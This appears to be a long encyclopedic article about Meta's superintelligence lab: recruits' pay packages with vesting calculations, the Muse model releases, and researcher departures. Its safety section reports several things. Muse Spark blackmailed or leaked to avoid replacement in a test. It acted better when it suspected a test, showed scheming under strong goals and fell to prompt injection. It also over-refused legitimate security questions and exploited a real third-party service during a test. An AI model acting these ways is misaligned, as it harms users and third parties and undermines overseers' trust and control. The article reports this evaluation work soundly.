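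The figure could still be roughly right. Bansal was a foundational contributor to o1, Bosworth accepted that some people had offers of this size, and Bloomberg reported more than $200 million over several years for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on foundation models. But Bosworth said the largest sums were only for a few leadership roles, and Zuckerberg's memo introduced Bansal as one of the researchers. A total of around $100 million over several years is plausible for him, but a signing bonus of that size is much less plausible, because that claim rests on a reading of Altman's remark that both Bosworth and a recruit rejected.

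### The parts of a package

Bloomberg's report on Pang, which 9to5Mac quotes, described the packages at MSL as a base salary, a signing bonus and Meta shares, with the shares worth the most.

Salary is a small part of a package this large. Lutz put the median annual pay for Meta research scientists at around $400,000, in an article that Fortune drafted with generative AI and had an editor check. At that rate, earning $100 million would take 250 years.

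A signing bonus is a payment, usually in cash, for joining a company. It often makes up for what the recruit gives up by leaving their previous job, and Bloomberg's sources said Meta might pay a larger one to people who had to give up valuable shares in a start-up. Employers commonly add a repayment clause. A simple clause requires an employee who leaves within the first year to return the whole bonus, while a prorated one reduces the amount owed with every month worked. Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 692 has limited such clauses in new contracts to two years and required them to be prorated, but Bansal had already joined Meta by then. Whether his contract had a repayment clause is not public.

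An employer that pays in shares typically promises a fixed number at the start and delivers them in instalments on a vesting schedule, most often over four years. An employee who leaves keeps the vested shares and loses the rest. Because the number is fixed, the value of each instalment rises and falls with the share price.

Meta seems to have added conditions to some recruits' pay. Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Reportedly Paying an Apple Engineer Over $200 Million* reports that most of Pang's package depended on share-price targets and years of service. TipRanks, also citing Bloomberg, notes that recruits might not receive all the money if they left early or the stock did badly. India.com's summary of the same reporting says that a target could be a certain percentage rise in Meta's share price each year, and that many recruits signed up for longer than four years.

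Other accounts describe faster payment. Lutz wrote that the share grants often vest immediately. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* describes large cash bonuses and says the money available upfront sometimes far exceeded the slowly vesting options at other companies. These accounts can all be true if Meta negotiated each deal separately, but in that case nobody can work out Bansal's schedule from Pang's.

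### A hypothetical package after 16 months

The figures in this example are hypothetical, before tax, and not an estimate of Bansal's pay. Suppose a researcher receives $100 million in shares that vest in 16 equal quarterly instalments, and leaves after 16 months, as Bansal did. Five full quarters, or 15 months, have passed. The vested shares are worth

V = G × (q / 16) × (P / P₀)

where G is the value of the grant at the start, q is the number of full quarters worked, P₀ is the share price at the start and P is the price on leaving. If the price has not changed, V is $100 million × 5/16, or $31.25 million. If it has fallen by 10%, V is about $28.1 million. The researcher loses the other eleven instalments, worth $68.75 million at the original price.

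The result changes a good deal with the terms. Each package in this table also has a headline value of $100 million:

| Hypothetical terms | Kept after 16 months | If the shares have fallen 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Shares vest evenly over four years | $31.25 million | $28.1 million |
| Shares vest evenly over six years | $20.8 million | $18.8 million |
| Back-loaded: 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in successive years | $15 million | $13.5 million |
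| Front-loaded: 40% in the first year, then 20% a year | $45 million | $40.5 million |
| $20 million cash bonus, $80 million in shares over four years | $45 million | $42.5 million |
| The same, with a prorated two-year repayment clause | $38.3 million | $35.8 million |

In the last row, the researcher has worked 16 of the 24 months and must return a third of the bonus, about $6.7 million. The front-loaded row resembles a package that The New York Times reported for Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher: $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million in the first year. A performance condition could lower any of these results. If half the shares in the first row vested only if Meta's stock met a target, and the stock fell short, the researcher would keep about $15.6 million.

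It is unclear from Altman's remark whether the $100 million was a signing bonus or yearly pay, and this affects how much a researcher would receive even more than the schedule does. If it were a signing bonus with no repayment due, a researcher who left after 16 months would keep all $100 million. If it were yearly pay that arrived evenly, the researcher would have received about $133 million by then.

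### Why California employers depend on pay

In many places an employer can ask a new employee to sign a non-compete agreement, a promise not to work for a rival for some time after leaving. Fortune mentioned such agreements in June 2025 as one of the ways AI companies were trying to keep researchers.

Most noncompete agreements have no force in California, where Meta and OpenAI are based and where Bansal lived, so a researcher can leave Meta and immediately join a competitor. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain people from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. The main exceptions apply to owners who sell a business or leave a partnership. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's Supreme Court rejected an exception for narrow restrictions on employees.

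Trade-secret law still bars the researcher from taking Meta's code or documents or passing on its secrets, but not from using general skill and experience. That leaves money as the main contractual way to keep someone. In the hypothetical package with even vesting, a researcher who quits loses $6.25 million for each quarter not worked. With back-loading, the loss per quarter rises from $2.5 million in the first year to $10 million in the fourth, which gives the researcher more reason to stay in later years but gives a recruit less reason to sign.

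A rival can offer a signing bonus to cover a researcher's unvested shares, as Meta did for people who gave up start-up equity. Vesting is most effective at keeping researchers when no new employer would make up the loss, for instance when they want to start a company or work independently.

### Whether the pay makes sense

The argument in favour of such packages is that they are small compared with Meta's other costs. *Why Meta Is Paying AI Engineers $100M*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares them with the $66 billion to $72 billion that Meta planned to spend in 2025. Suppose, again hypothetically, that all eleven researchers in Zuckerberg's memo had received $100 million over four years. Meta would have paid them $275 million a year, or about 0.4% of that budget. If one researcher's judgement about what to train, and how, made the whole budget 0.04% more productive,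 the gain would exceed that researcher's pay of $25 million a year.

It is still a great deal of money by ordinary standards. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that median pay for chief executives at S&P companies was $17.1 million in 2024.

The calculation shows that Meta could afford the pay, but not that it got anything extra for the money. That depends on how much more a researcher contributes than the next-best one Meta could have hired for much less, which nobody outside the company can measure. Rivals can also raise their offers. OpenAI's stock-based pay had already grown more than fivefold in a year, to $4.4 billion, before Meta's campaign, and OpenAI then increased its offers further. Some of Meta's money therefore went to paying a higher market price for the same people.

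Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) compares the hiring to Facebook's $1 billion purchase of Instagram, another case of Zuckerberg spending heavily to catch up. The weakness of the hiring plan is that a researcher can resign, whereas Instagram's users and software belonged to Facebook after the sale.

Altman told his staff that Meta had missed its first choices and had to go far down its list, and that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". It is reasonable to think that if Meta makes offers to many people, those who care most about money are the most likely to accept, and they may also be the most likely to accept the next offer. Storyboard18's *Why Anthropic’s AI talent rejected Mark Zuckerberg’s Rs 862 crore offers* (2025) reports that top researchers at Anthropic were turning Meta down, which fits this account. Pang's move to OpenAI in February 2026, about seven months after Meta hired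 him, also fits it to some extent.

Altman had an obvious interest in saying so, because he was losing staff to Meta. OpenAI had built its own lab partly with very large packages, according to Axios, and he said on his brother's podcast that everybody at OpenAI would do great financially if it succeeded. A more useful difference is that OpenAI's value rests on its AI models, so its researchers can hope to raise the value of their own shares. Meta's share price depends mostly on advertising, so a researcher at MSL gains from a good year at Instagram whether or not the models improve.

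Very high pay can also make it easier for people to leave for reasons that have little to do with greed. A researcher who has already kept $30 million does not need another $6 million a quarter and can spend years on an idea that may fail. Loyalty to a project can keep people from leaving as soon. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Tulloch, who eventually joined Meta, put off leaving until the company had launched the Muse agent.

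## The Muse models

Between April and October 2026, while Bansal was at Meta, MSL released five versions of its main language model, along with image and video models, a programming tool and a personal assistant. The first version trailed rival models in programming and on long tasks. By October, the largest version led them on a few tests and was slightly behind on others, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

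### Muse Spark

Muse Spark, the April model, is a reasoning model that accepts both text and images and can use software tools. Meta released it first in the Meta AI app and website, and planned to add it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its AI glasses within weeks. Among outside developers, only a few selected partners had access at first.

Muse Spark is closed, unlike the Llama models, which anyone could download and run. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy. Zuckerberg promised the same day that the Muse family would also include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta's shares jumped 6% on the release. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr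 Wang*, treated the model as a bellwether for Zuckerberg's whole AI push.

Meta has disclosed more about how it measured the training than about what it changed. For pre-training, Meta lists improvements to the model's architecture, the optimisation and the choice of data, without details. It then compared the old and new recipes with a scaling law, a curve that relates a model's loss to the computing spent on training it. A simple version is

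L = a · C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computing, and a and b are numbers fitted to a series of small models. If b were 0.05, a hypothetical value, ten times as much computing would lower the loss by about 11%. Meta asked how much computing each recipe needed to reach the same level, and found that the new one needed less than a tenth of what Llama 4 Maverick had.

That is a large saving, but Maverick was a weak model to compare with. Meta says Muse Spark was also much more efficient than the leading base models "available for comparison". These presumably exclude the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are closed and whose base versions outsiders cannot study.

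Meta also publishes a summary of the training data. AIAL, an Irish research group, assessed the summary in July 2026 and scored it 72 for transparency but only 48 for usefulness, as AIAL's *Muse Spark* shows.

For reinforcement learning, Meta reports pass@1, the share of training problems the model solves in one attempt, and pass@16, the share it solves at least once in 16 attempts. Both rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps brought a similar gain.

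Reinforcement learning can make a model repeat whatever already works, so that it solves some problems reliably and others never. The second measure, pass@16, is meant to catch this common failure. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with 16 attempts the first model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the second model's pass@16 is still 50%. Meta's curves suggest that this failure did not occur in Muse Spark, and accuracy also rose on problems it had not trained on.

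Like o1, Muse Spark gets better results when it reasons for longer, but Meta has to pay for the extra computing each time one of its users asks something. It therefore rewarded correct answers and subtracted a penalty for long reasoning. Meta gives no formula, but a simple reward of this kind would be

R = c − λT

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, T is the length of the reasoning in thousands of tokens (pieces of words), and λ sets the price of length. With λ at 0.01, a correct answer after 20,000 tokens earns 0.8 and one after 5,000 earns 0.95. On AIME problems, Meta saw the reasoning grow longer at first, then shrink sharply as the model found shorter routes to the answer, and then lengthen again as its accuracy rose further.

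Muse Spark's Contemplating mode instead uses extra computing to have several agents reason in parallel and combine their work. Four agents that write 10,000 tokens each use about as much computing as one that writes 40,000, but the user waits little longer than for one agent to write 10,000. In this mode, Muse Spark scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects.

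The model had clear gaps in its standard reasoning mode. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, gives these scores alongside those of three rival models from that spring. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 70.8 | 47.8 | 51.0 | 78.0 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory protocols) | 87.3 | 77.5 | – | 89.9 |
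| AIRS-Bench (AI research tasks) | 64.8 | 74.3 | 74.1 | 78.5 |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | 15.8 | 18.6 | 52.0 | 40.7 |
| CyberGym (security flaws in real software) | 43.5 | – | 66.6 | – |

The gap on MLE-bench is probably smaller than it looks, because Meta's staff found that Claude and Gemini seemed to have memorized winning solutions to some of the competitions. The general pattern still agrees with *Life After Llama*, a DeepLearning.AI article, which found Muse Spark ahead on some health and image tests and behind in coding and agentic work. Meta had worked with more than 1,000 physicians on the health training data, and it named coding and long agentic tasks as weaknesses in its launch post.

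### What the safety tests of Muse Spark found

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Meta rates a model "high risk" in one of these areas if it could contribute substantially to a listed threat scenario, such as a small group with little skill carrying out complex laboratory work. Meta may release such a model only after safeguards reduce the remaining risk to "moderate or lower".

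Without safeguards, Muse Spark reached "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons. It did substantially better than human experts on questions about laboratory problems, and did well on tests that Meta built around the practical obstacles to an attack. On these tests, it scored 66.7 for chemical threats, 50.0 for biological threats and 92.0 for carrying out an operation. An openly downloadable model, which Meta does not name, had similar scores of 53.3, 56.3 and 92.0. Part of this danger therefore already existed, although Meta AI reaches far more people than a model they have to download and run themselves.

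Meta added filters and trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. On BioTIER, a set of dangerous biological requests, the finished system refused 98.0%, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 75.4% for GPT-5.4 and 59.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The safeguards also blocked harmless questions. Meta AI's fast mode refused 30.3% of legitimate questions about computer security, compared with 11.0% for the model without the extra filters.

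Muse Spark was easier to manipulate than most of its rivals. When another language model attacked it over several turns and adapted to its replies, the attacks succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. On AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads, 11.7% of attacks worked on Muse Spark and no more than 3.0% on any of the three rivals.

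In a test called Agentic Misalignment, the model plays an agent that oversees a company's email. It learns that the company plans to replace it or restrict its autonomy, or that its assigned goal conflicts with the company's new direction. The only ways to protect itself or its goal are blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die. Across 234 variations, Muse Spark recognised that an action was harmful and took it anyway 47.7% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about as often, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Meta says the test is unrealistic because it leaves no ethical way to protect the goal, and that Muse Spark did not have the test agent's powers in Meta AI.

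Other results are hard to interpret because Muse Spark often recognised that it was being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined a version from shortly before the launch and found the highest rate of this "evaluation awareness" it had ever observed. Apollo's *Scheming research* repeats the finding. The model's reasoning named Apollo and described scenarios as alignment tests. Apollo also looked for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal that conflicts with what its developer wants. It found little scheming in realistic settings but much more when it gave the model a strong goal and favourable conditions.

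Meta then ran a classifier over Muse Spark's reasoning in its own tests. The classifier flagged suspicion in 17.6% of cases on average on public benchmarks, and in 1.0% on tests that Meta had never published. The model's training data may have included information about the public benchmarks, or the unpublished tests may have been more realistic.

In three of 20 evaluations, Meta found a statistically significant difference in Muse Spark's behaviour when it suspected a test, though the detailed analysis covered only ten of the 20. The model behaved better when suspicious in all three. On questions that have no answer, for example, it correctly declined to give one 82% of the time when it suspected a test and 57% of the time otherwise. This doesn't prove that suspicion caused the improvement, since an obvious trick question is easier to recognise as a test and easier to handle. Meta also acknowledges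 that a model could recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. The company decided that the problem should not delay the release.

Meta's researchers also used PropensityBench, which the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* describes as university-led. It is less independent than that title suggests, because Scale AI, which Meta partly owns, helped develop it, and Meta ran the test itself. In June, Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* assessed the parallel Contemplating mode separately and gave it the same risk ratings.

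### Muse Spark 1.1 and computer use

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July and opened it to outside developers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* presents it as a model for agents, with large gains in programming, tool use and computer use. Muse Image, an image generator, came out the same week.

In tool use, the model writes a request, such as a search or a line of code, and another program carries it out and returns the result. Computer use is more general, because the model works with the same screen a person would. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) describes tests in which the model receives a screenshot and replies with actions such as clicking at a certain point, typing or scrolling. The computer carries them out and sends back a new screenshot.

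One of these tests, OSWorld 2.0, has 108 office-style jobs that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. The model may use up to 500 steps, and a program then checks the files and settings it leaves behind. Messages that arrive during a job can change what the model has to do, and some jobs require it to ask the user a question. A small early mistake can spoil the rest of a job, so a model can be good at single clicks and still finish few jobs.

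Meta compared 1.1 with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but newer models were already out. Fortune (2026) noted that 1.1 was behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on one coding leaderboard, and that Meta did not say how 1.1 compared with its rivals' latest releases.

The evaluation report does show how much the model had changed in three months:

| Test | Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Spark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
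|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, hacking contests (higher is more capable) | 92.9 | 65.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | – |
| CyberGym (higher is more capable) | 59.0 | 43.5 | 81.8 | 78.8 | – |
| CyScenarioBench, longer attacks (higher is more capable) | 0.5 | 0.0 | 26.0 | 16.6 | – |
| AIRS-Bench (higher is more capable) | 77.0 | – | 86.0 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| StrongREJECT, manipulation by users (lower is safer) | 0.5 | 25.2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 51.0 |
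| AgentDojo, hidden instructions (lower is safer) | 0.7 | 11.9 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| Agentic Misalignment (lower is safer) | 1.1 | 47.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.6 |

These figures are not always comparable with those from April. Gemini 3.1 Pro's AIRS-Bench score rose from 78.5 to 83.0 even though the model was the same, so Meta probably changed how it ran the test.

Muse Spark 1.1 could now solve nearly all the contest problems in Cybench, but it almost never completed the longer attacks in CyScenarioBench. Meta decided it could no longer rule out "high risk" for cyberattacks without safeguards, and it added more safeguards before the release.

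The fall from 47.7% to 1.1% on Agentic Misalignment is harder to judge. Meta had said in April that it was working on this behaviour, and the new model also resisted manipulation much better, so a real improvement is likely. But the test is public, and Muse Spark had been good at recognising public tests. Version 1.1 also scored 55.1 on a test of situational awareness, up from its predecessor's 29.3. It may have recognised the scenario as a test, so the low rate is weaker evidence than it would be if the model had taken the scenario for real.

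Meta has also begun to look for problems in ordinary use. Each night, a fresh copy of the model reviews each of roughly a thousand real conversations for mistakes, and Meta gives its developers only a combined summary. The copies rated most conversations as basically sound, but a model is poor at detecting faults it shares with the model under review.

AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* links the model to an incident in August, during a cybersecurity evaluation that Meta conducted with a company called Irregular. The testers meant the model to attack only a simulated target, but human error in the set-up reportedly gave it access to the internet, and it exploited a security flaw in a third party's real service.

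### The Muse agent and the open models

By the end of August, Meta had also released Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code, its tool for programmers. Version 1.3 followed on 2 September. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) describes a model that can keep several jobs apart in one long conversation, asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous and checks with the user before taking a consequential step. Meta had trained the model with many harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, so that it would not depend on any one of them. Meta held back the highest reasoning setting until it had finished more safety tests.

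Six days later, Meta launched the Muse agent and a family of open-source models, as Albergotti reported. With these models, Zuckerberg kept his April promise within five months, although Meta's most capable models remained closed. Muse Video also came out in September.

Keverenge (2026) reports in *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini* that the Muse agent works across a person's apps, uses their personal information and continues tasks in the background. Keverenge's colleagues at Android Authority found it surprisingly useful. According to a headline in Fortune, Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people had used Muse and that he had to get the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits to meet demand. The number of users may be a better sign of success for Meta than a benchmark score, since the company set out to build AI for private life. However, the figure includes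 everyone who has used Muse at all, and a company with billions of existing customers can get people to try a product more easily than it can get them to use it regularly.

In April, Meta tested Muse Spark on CIMemories, which gives a model facts about a user and checks whether it reveals them where they don't belong. Muse Spark leaked 78.3% of the facts, counting a fact as leaked if the model revealed it in even one unsuitable context. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked 82.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.9% and GPT-5.4 5.1%. Meta noted at the time that the test concerned agentic uses that Meta AI did not yet support. The Muse agent supports them, but it runs on later versions of Muse Spark, so the April figure cannot be applied to it directly.

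### Muse Wonder and Meta's position now

On 12 October, Meta released Muse Wonder and a more capable version, Muse Wonder Full. Meta trained both models at Prometheus, a data centre with about a gigawatt of power. They accept text, images, audio and video but answer only in text, and they can take in up to a million tokens at once. Developers can use Muse Wonder through Meta's API, while Muse Wonder Full is for Muse Code subscribers. Meta also planned to bring Muse Wonder to the Muse agent, starting with paying users.

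Meta attributes much of the progress to larger base models, the models that come out of pre-training. It compared Wonder Full with the earlier Muse Spark 1.3 on two sets of tasks, one resembling those used in post-training and one that post-training had not targeted. Based on how Muse Spark 1.3's scores on the two sets were related, Wonder Full did better on the second set than its score on the first would predict. If this holds generally, the same post-training helps more with tasks it didn't target when the base model is larger, and such tasks make up most of a personal assistant's work. However, Meta chose both sets of tasks and compared only two models.

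The results against rivals were mixed. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*, reports a comparison with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5:

- On a test of legal work in which a document passes only if it meets every criterion, Wonder Full passed 13.1% of tasks. GPT-6 Astra was next with 8.6%.
- On SWE-Marathon, which consists of long software projects, Wonder Full scored 57.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 46.3%. Meta warns that this was not a controlled comparison.
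- On ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a whole program from nothing, Opus 5.5 won by 70.5% to 59%.
- Opus 5.5 also did better on a health test and on a newer version of the computer-use test OSWorld.

The firm Artificial Analysis runs its own tests on every model, so its index is the fairest single comparison. It scored Opus 5.5 at 58 and Wonder Full at 56. Six months after the first Muse model, which had serious gaps in coding, Meta was close to matching the best models then on sale.

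It has probably fallen further behind since. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the models that Wonder Full had roughly matched, each scored about 21%. Fable 5.2 also scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, well above the 58% that Muse Spark's Contemplating mode had reached in April. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also released in November, appears comparable to Fable 5.2. On the standard version of the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, it scored 70.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to two articles by Mowshowitz that month.

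Google's Gemini 4 is harder to compare with Meta's models because Meta's October comparison, as Riley describes it, included only models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On this evidence, Meta is at least one release behind Anthropic and OpenAI, a much better position than after Llama 4.

Meta has published less about the safety of Muse Wonder than about that of Muse Spark. Its evaluation report for the original Muse Spark came out within three weeks of the model's release, and its report for version 1.1 was dated the day of the release. For Muse Wonder, it published a model card and promised a full safety report soon. Riley writes that in the card, Meta does not rule out that Wonder Full is "high risk" for chemical and biological threats without safeguards, and rates it "moderate or lower" in all three areas with safeguards.

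### Bansal's share in the models

Bansal helped build the Muse models, but Meta's posts and safety reports do not credit him with any particular part. Meta attributes Muse Wonder to "teams across Meta", and its evaluation reports list teams as authors and name one employee as a contact. Meta reportedly hired him for his work on reasoning models, but this doesn't show what he did on Muse Spark.

Even with full access to Meta's records, it would be hard to say how much of a model's performance came from Bansal, partly because improvements affect one another. Suppose a model scores 50 on a test. Change A alone raises the score to 54, change B alone raises it to 52, and the two together raise it to 62. If A came first, it added 4 points, but if it came second, it added 10. Averaging over both orders gives A 7 points and B 5, but this requires a separate result for every combination of changes.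 With 20 changes, that would mean training a large model more than a million times, which is impractical.

Labs get around this by testing changes on small models, as Meta did when it measured its new pre-training recipe. These tests measure the value of a method, which several people usually helped develop. One may have had the idea, another may have made it work on thousands of chips, and a third may have noticed that the test was faulty. Some of the most valuable work doesn't show up in the model, such as persuading colleagues to drop an expensive experiment that would have failed.

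A researcher's value to Meta also depends on what would have happened without them. If somebody else at the lab would have had the same idea two months later, the researcher's contribution was to give the lab that idea two months sooner. That can matter a great deal when rivals release a new model every few weeks, but benchmark scores don't measure the time saved.

The quality of later Muse models will not show how much Bansal's work at Meta mattered. A model takes many months to build, so the next ones will still include work from his time there, and they will also draw on larger data centres and new colleagues' ideas. His part in o1 remains better documented than anything he did at Meta, because OpenAI published a list of contributors.

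## Other recruits who left: the early exits of 2025, Jiahui Yu and Andrew Tulloch

Avi Verma, Ethan Knight and Rishabh Agarwal left MSL before Bansal did, in the summer of 2025, within two months of the division's founding. Jiahui Yu and Andrew Tulloch, who both worked in TBD Lab, announced their departures less than four weeks apart in August and September 2026.

### The exits of August 2025

Verma and Knight each returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta, according to a Wired report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025). Knight had also worked at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Neither man's reasons for leaving were public at the time, and Meta's offers to them are not public.

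In one respect, the first month is the most expensive time to resign. Under the hypothetical package that vests in equal quarterly installments, someone who leaves before completing a quarter loses all $100 million in shares. If the package includes a $20 million bonus with a prorated two-year repayment clause, they keep at most about $830,000 of it. But somebody who has just changed jobs can also go back fairly easily, because the old employer knows their work and may not have replaced them yet. OpenAI was revising its own pay that summer and may have made up some of the loss. The two cases therefore show that Meta's terms, whatever they were, did not keep Verma and Knight for even a month, but not that the two cared little about money.

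Meta spokesman Dave Arnold confirmed to The Verge that Knight had left TBD Lab. He added that Verma and Agarwal had belonged to the larger superintelligence organisation, not to the core team. That distinction matters for judging Meta's hiring plan, although The Decoder dismissed it as PR hair-splitting. MSL had about 3,000 employees, so if, hypothetically, 10% of them left each year, it would lose about 25 people a month. TBD Lab had only a couple of dozen researchers, so Knight alone made up about 4% of them. If Meta's distinction is right, Knight's exit was the most awkward of the three.

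Agarwal announced his departure on 25 August. He had worked at Google Brain and DeepMind and joined Meta in April, before MSL existed, so he was not part of Zuckerberg's summer recruitment. He later moved to the superintelligence team and spent less than two months there. In a post on X, he called leaving a "tough decision" and praised Meta's "talent and compute density", but wrote that he had "felt the pull to take on a different kind of risk".

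He later worked on a start-up, which makes the phrase easier to understand. A researcher at Meta draws a salary and receives shares in a very profitable company, even if the model they spend years on disappoints. An early employee at a start-up can own a much larger part of the business, but the shares may turn out to be worthless.

The Decoder suggested other possible motives, including doubts about Meta's technical direction and friction over the pay gap between existing staff and new recruits. Agarwal joined in April, shortly before the largest offers, so resentment over pay would be understandable, but The Decoder had no evidence for either motive. His post is better evidence of what attracted him elsewhere than of what, if anything, he disliked at Meta, because people who leave a job rarely complain in public about colleagues they may want to work with again.

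Chaya Nayak, who had led generative AI work at Meta for years, also went to OpenAI that month. The Decoder covered her exit with the others, but she was a longtime Meta manager rather than a new recruit.

### Shengjia Zhao's new title

Zhao, who like Bansal had worked on o1 before moving to Meta, also nearly returned to OpenAI. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that he had threatened to go back and had signed paperwork to do so. Meta responded by giving him the title of chief AI scientist, according to four people familiar with the matter. LeCun already held that title for Meta as a whole, so Zhao's presumably covered only MSL.

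On 6 August, less than six weeks after Zuckerberg announced MSL, Axios quoted a post in which he wrote that Zhao would "set the research agenda and scientific direction for our new lab". If the Financial Times has the order of events right, Zhao was ready to leave within weeks of MSL's creation.

Andy Stone, another Meta spokesman, replied that Zhao had co-founded MSL and held a leadership role from the start. As The Decoder pointed out, that doesn't contradict the report that he nearly left. Zhao may have directed the research informally from the first day and wanted Meta to make the role official. In his memo of 30 June, Zuckerberg had put Wang and Friedman in charge and had not mentioned a chief scientist.

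Nearly all of Zhao's pay must still have been unvested at that point, unless Meta gave him a very large signing bonus. According to the Financial Times, the prospect of that money was not enough to keep him, and Meta offered him authority over the research. He may also have received more money, since a signed agreement with a rival puts an employee in a strong position to ask for both. But Meta could not have kept many people this way, because a lab can have only one chief scientist.

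### Jiahui Yu

Yu was one of the eleven researchers in Zuckerberg's memo. 智东西 gives a detailed account of his career. Born in 1995 in Cixi, in eastern China, he entered a university programme for gifted teenagers and later completed a PhD at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. At Google, he co-led Gemini's multimodal work, which deals with images, sound and video as well as text. He then spent two years at OpenAI, where he led research on the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini and on how GPT-4o perceives images and sound.

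Yu joined Meta in June 2025 and, according to 智东西, set up TBD Lab with Zuckerberg and Wang. His team worked on Muse Spark, its voice mode, Muse Image and Muse Video. At release, Muse Spark scored 52 on the version of Artificial Analysis' index then in use, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick, and ranked between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. That index measures general ability, so the improvement reflects the whole lab's work, not just that of Yu's team.

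Yu announced on 14 August 2026 that he was leaving to found a company. He had been at Meta for 14 months, and Muse Spark 1.2 had come out eight days earlier. He wrote that he had gradually become aware of something crucial to humanity's future that very few people were exploring, and that he wanted to give it all his energy. He did not say what it was. He called his time at Meta inspiring and rewarding, and several colleagues publicly wished him well.

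Yu's post is friendly, but he had good reason to write it that way whatever he thought of Meta, since a founder may soon need to recruit former colleagues and raise money. His vagueness about what he plans to do is also normal for someone with a business idea that others could copy.

His pay is not public, and the $100 million that 智东西 mentions is a guess. If the hypothetical package had vested in equal quarterly installments, he would have left with $25 million in shares and given up $75 million. Waiting one more month would have brought him another $6.25 million.

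As a founder, Yu had no new employer to replace the shares he lost by leaving Meta. He may have expected his company to be worth more to him than the rest of his Meta pay, either in money or because he cared about the work. He may also have already earned enough that the money made little difference.

智东西 concluded that Zuckerberg's strategy of using enormous pay to keep people was failing. It also pointed to Ruoming Pang, who had moved to OpenAI in February, and Pengchuan Zhang, a Meta research scientist who went there the same month to work on robotics and world models, which predict how an environment will change. Those two moves support the conclusion better than Yu's does because both went to a competitor, while Yu's new company may or may not compete with Meta.

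The article also questioned how Meta's multimodal work would progress without Yu. Two months later, Meta released Muse Wonder, which accepts images, audio and video, so his departure did not stop that work. But he was probably still at Meta for much of its development, so the release cannot show how well the team does without him.

### The $1.5 billion offer to Andrew Tulloch

Tulloch first worked at Meta for 11 years, then left in 2023 for OpenAI, where, according to his website, he helped train GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3. He and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, were among the founders of Thinking Machines Lab. Meta tried to buy the company in 2025, but Murati rejected the approach, according to a report cited in TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*.

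Meta then tried to recruit Tulloch himself, and Zuckerberg reportedly approached him in person. The Wall Street Journal reported that the package could be worth up to $1.5 billion over six years or more. Stone told Axios in a statement that the reports of the offer were "inaccurate and ridiculous". By early August 2025, Tulloch had not accepted it.

The $1.5 billion was a maximum. It assumed the highest possible bonuses and an exceptionally strong share price, as 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026) explains in its summary of the Journal's reporting. A hypothetical calculation shows how much such assumptions matter. Suppose Meta offered shares worth G at the day's price, in six equal yearly instalments, and the share price then changed by a fraction g each year. Adding up what each instalment is worth on the day it vests gives

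V = (G / 6) × [(1 + g) + (1 + g)² + … + (1 + g)⁶]

With G at $750 million, the total would be:

| Yearly change in the share price | Total value over six years |
|---|---|
| −10% | $527 million |
| 0% | $750 million |
| +10% | $1.06 billion |
| +20% | $1.49 billion |

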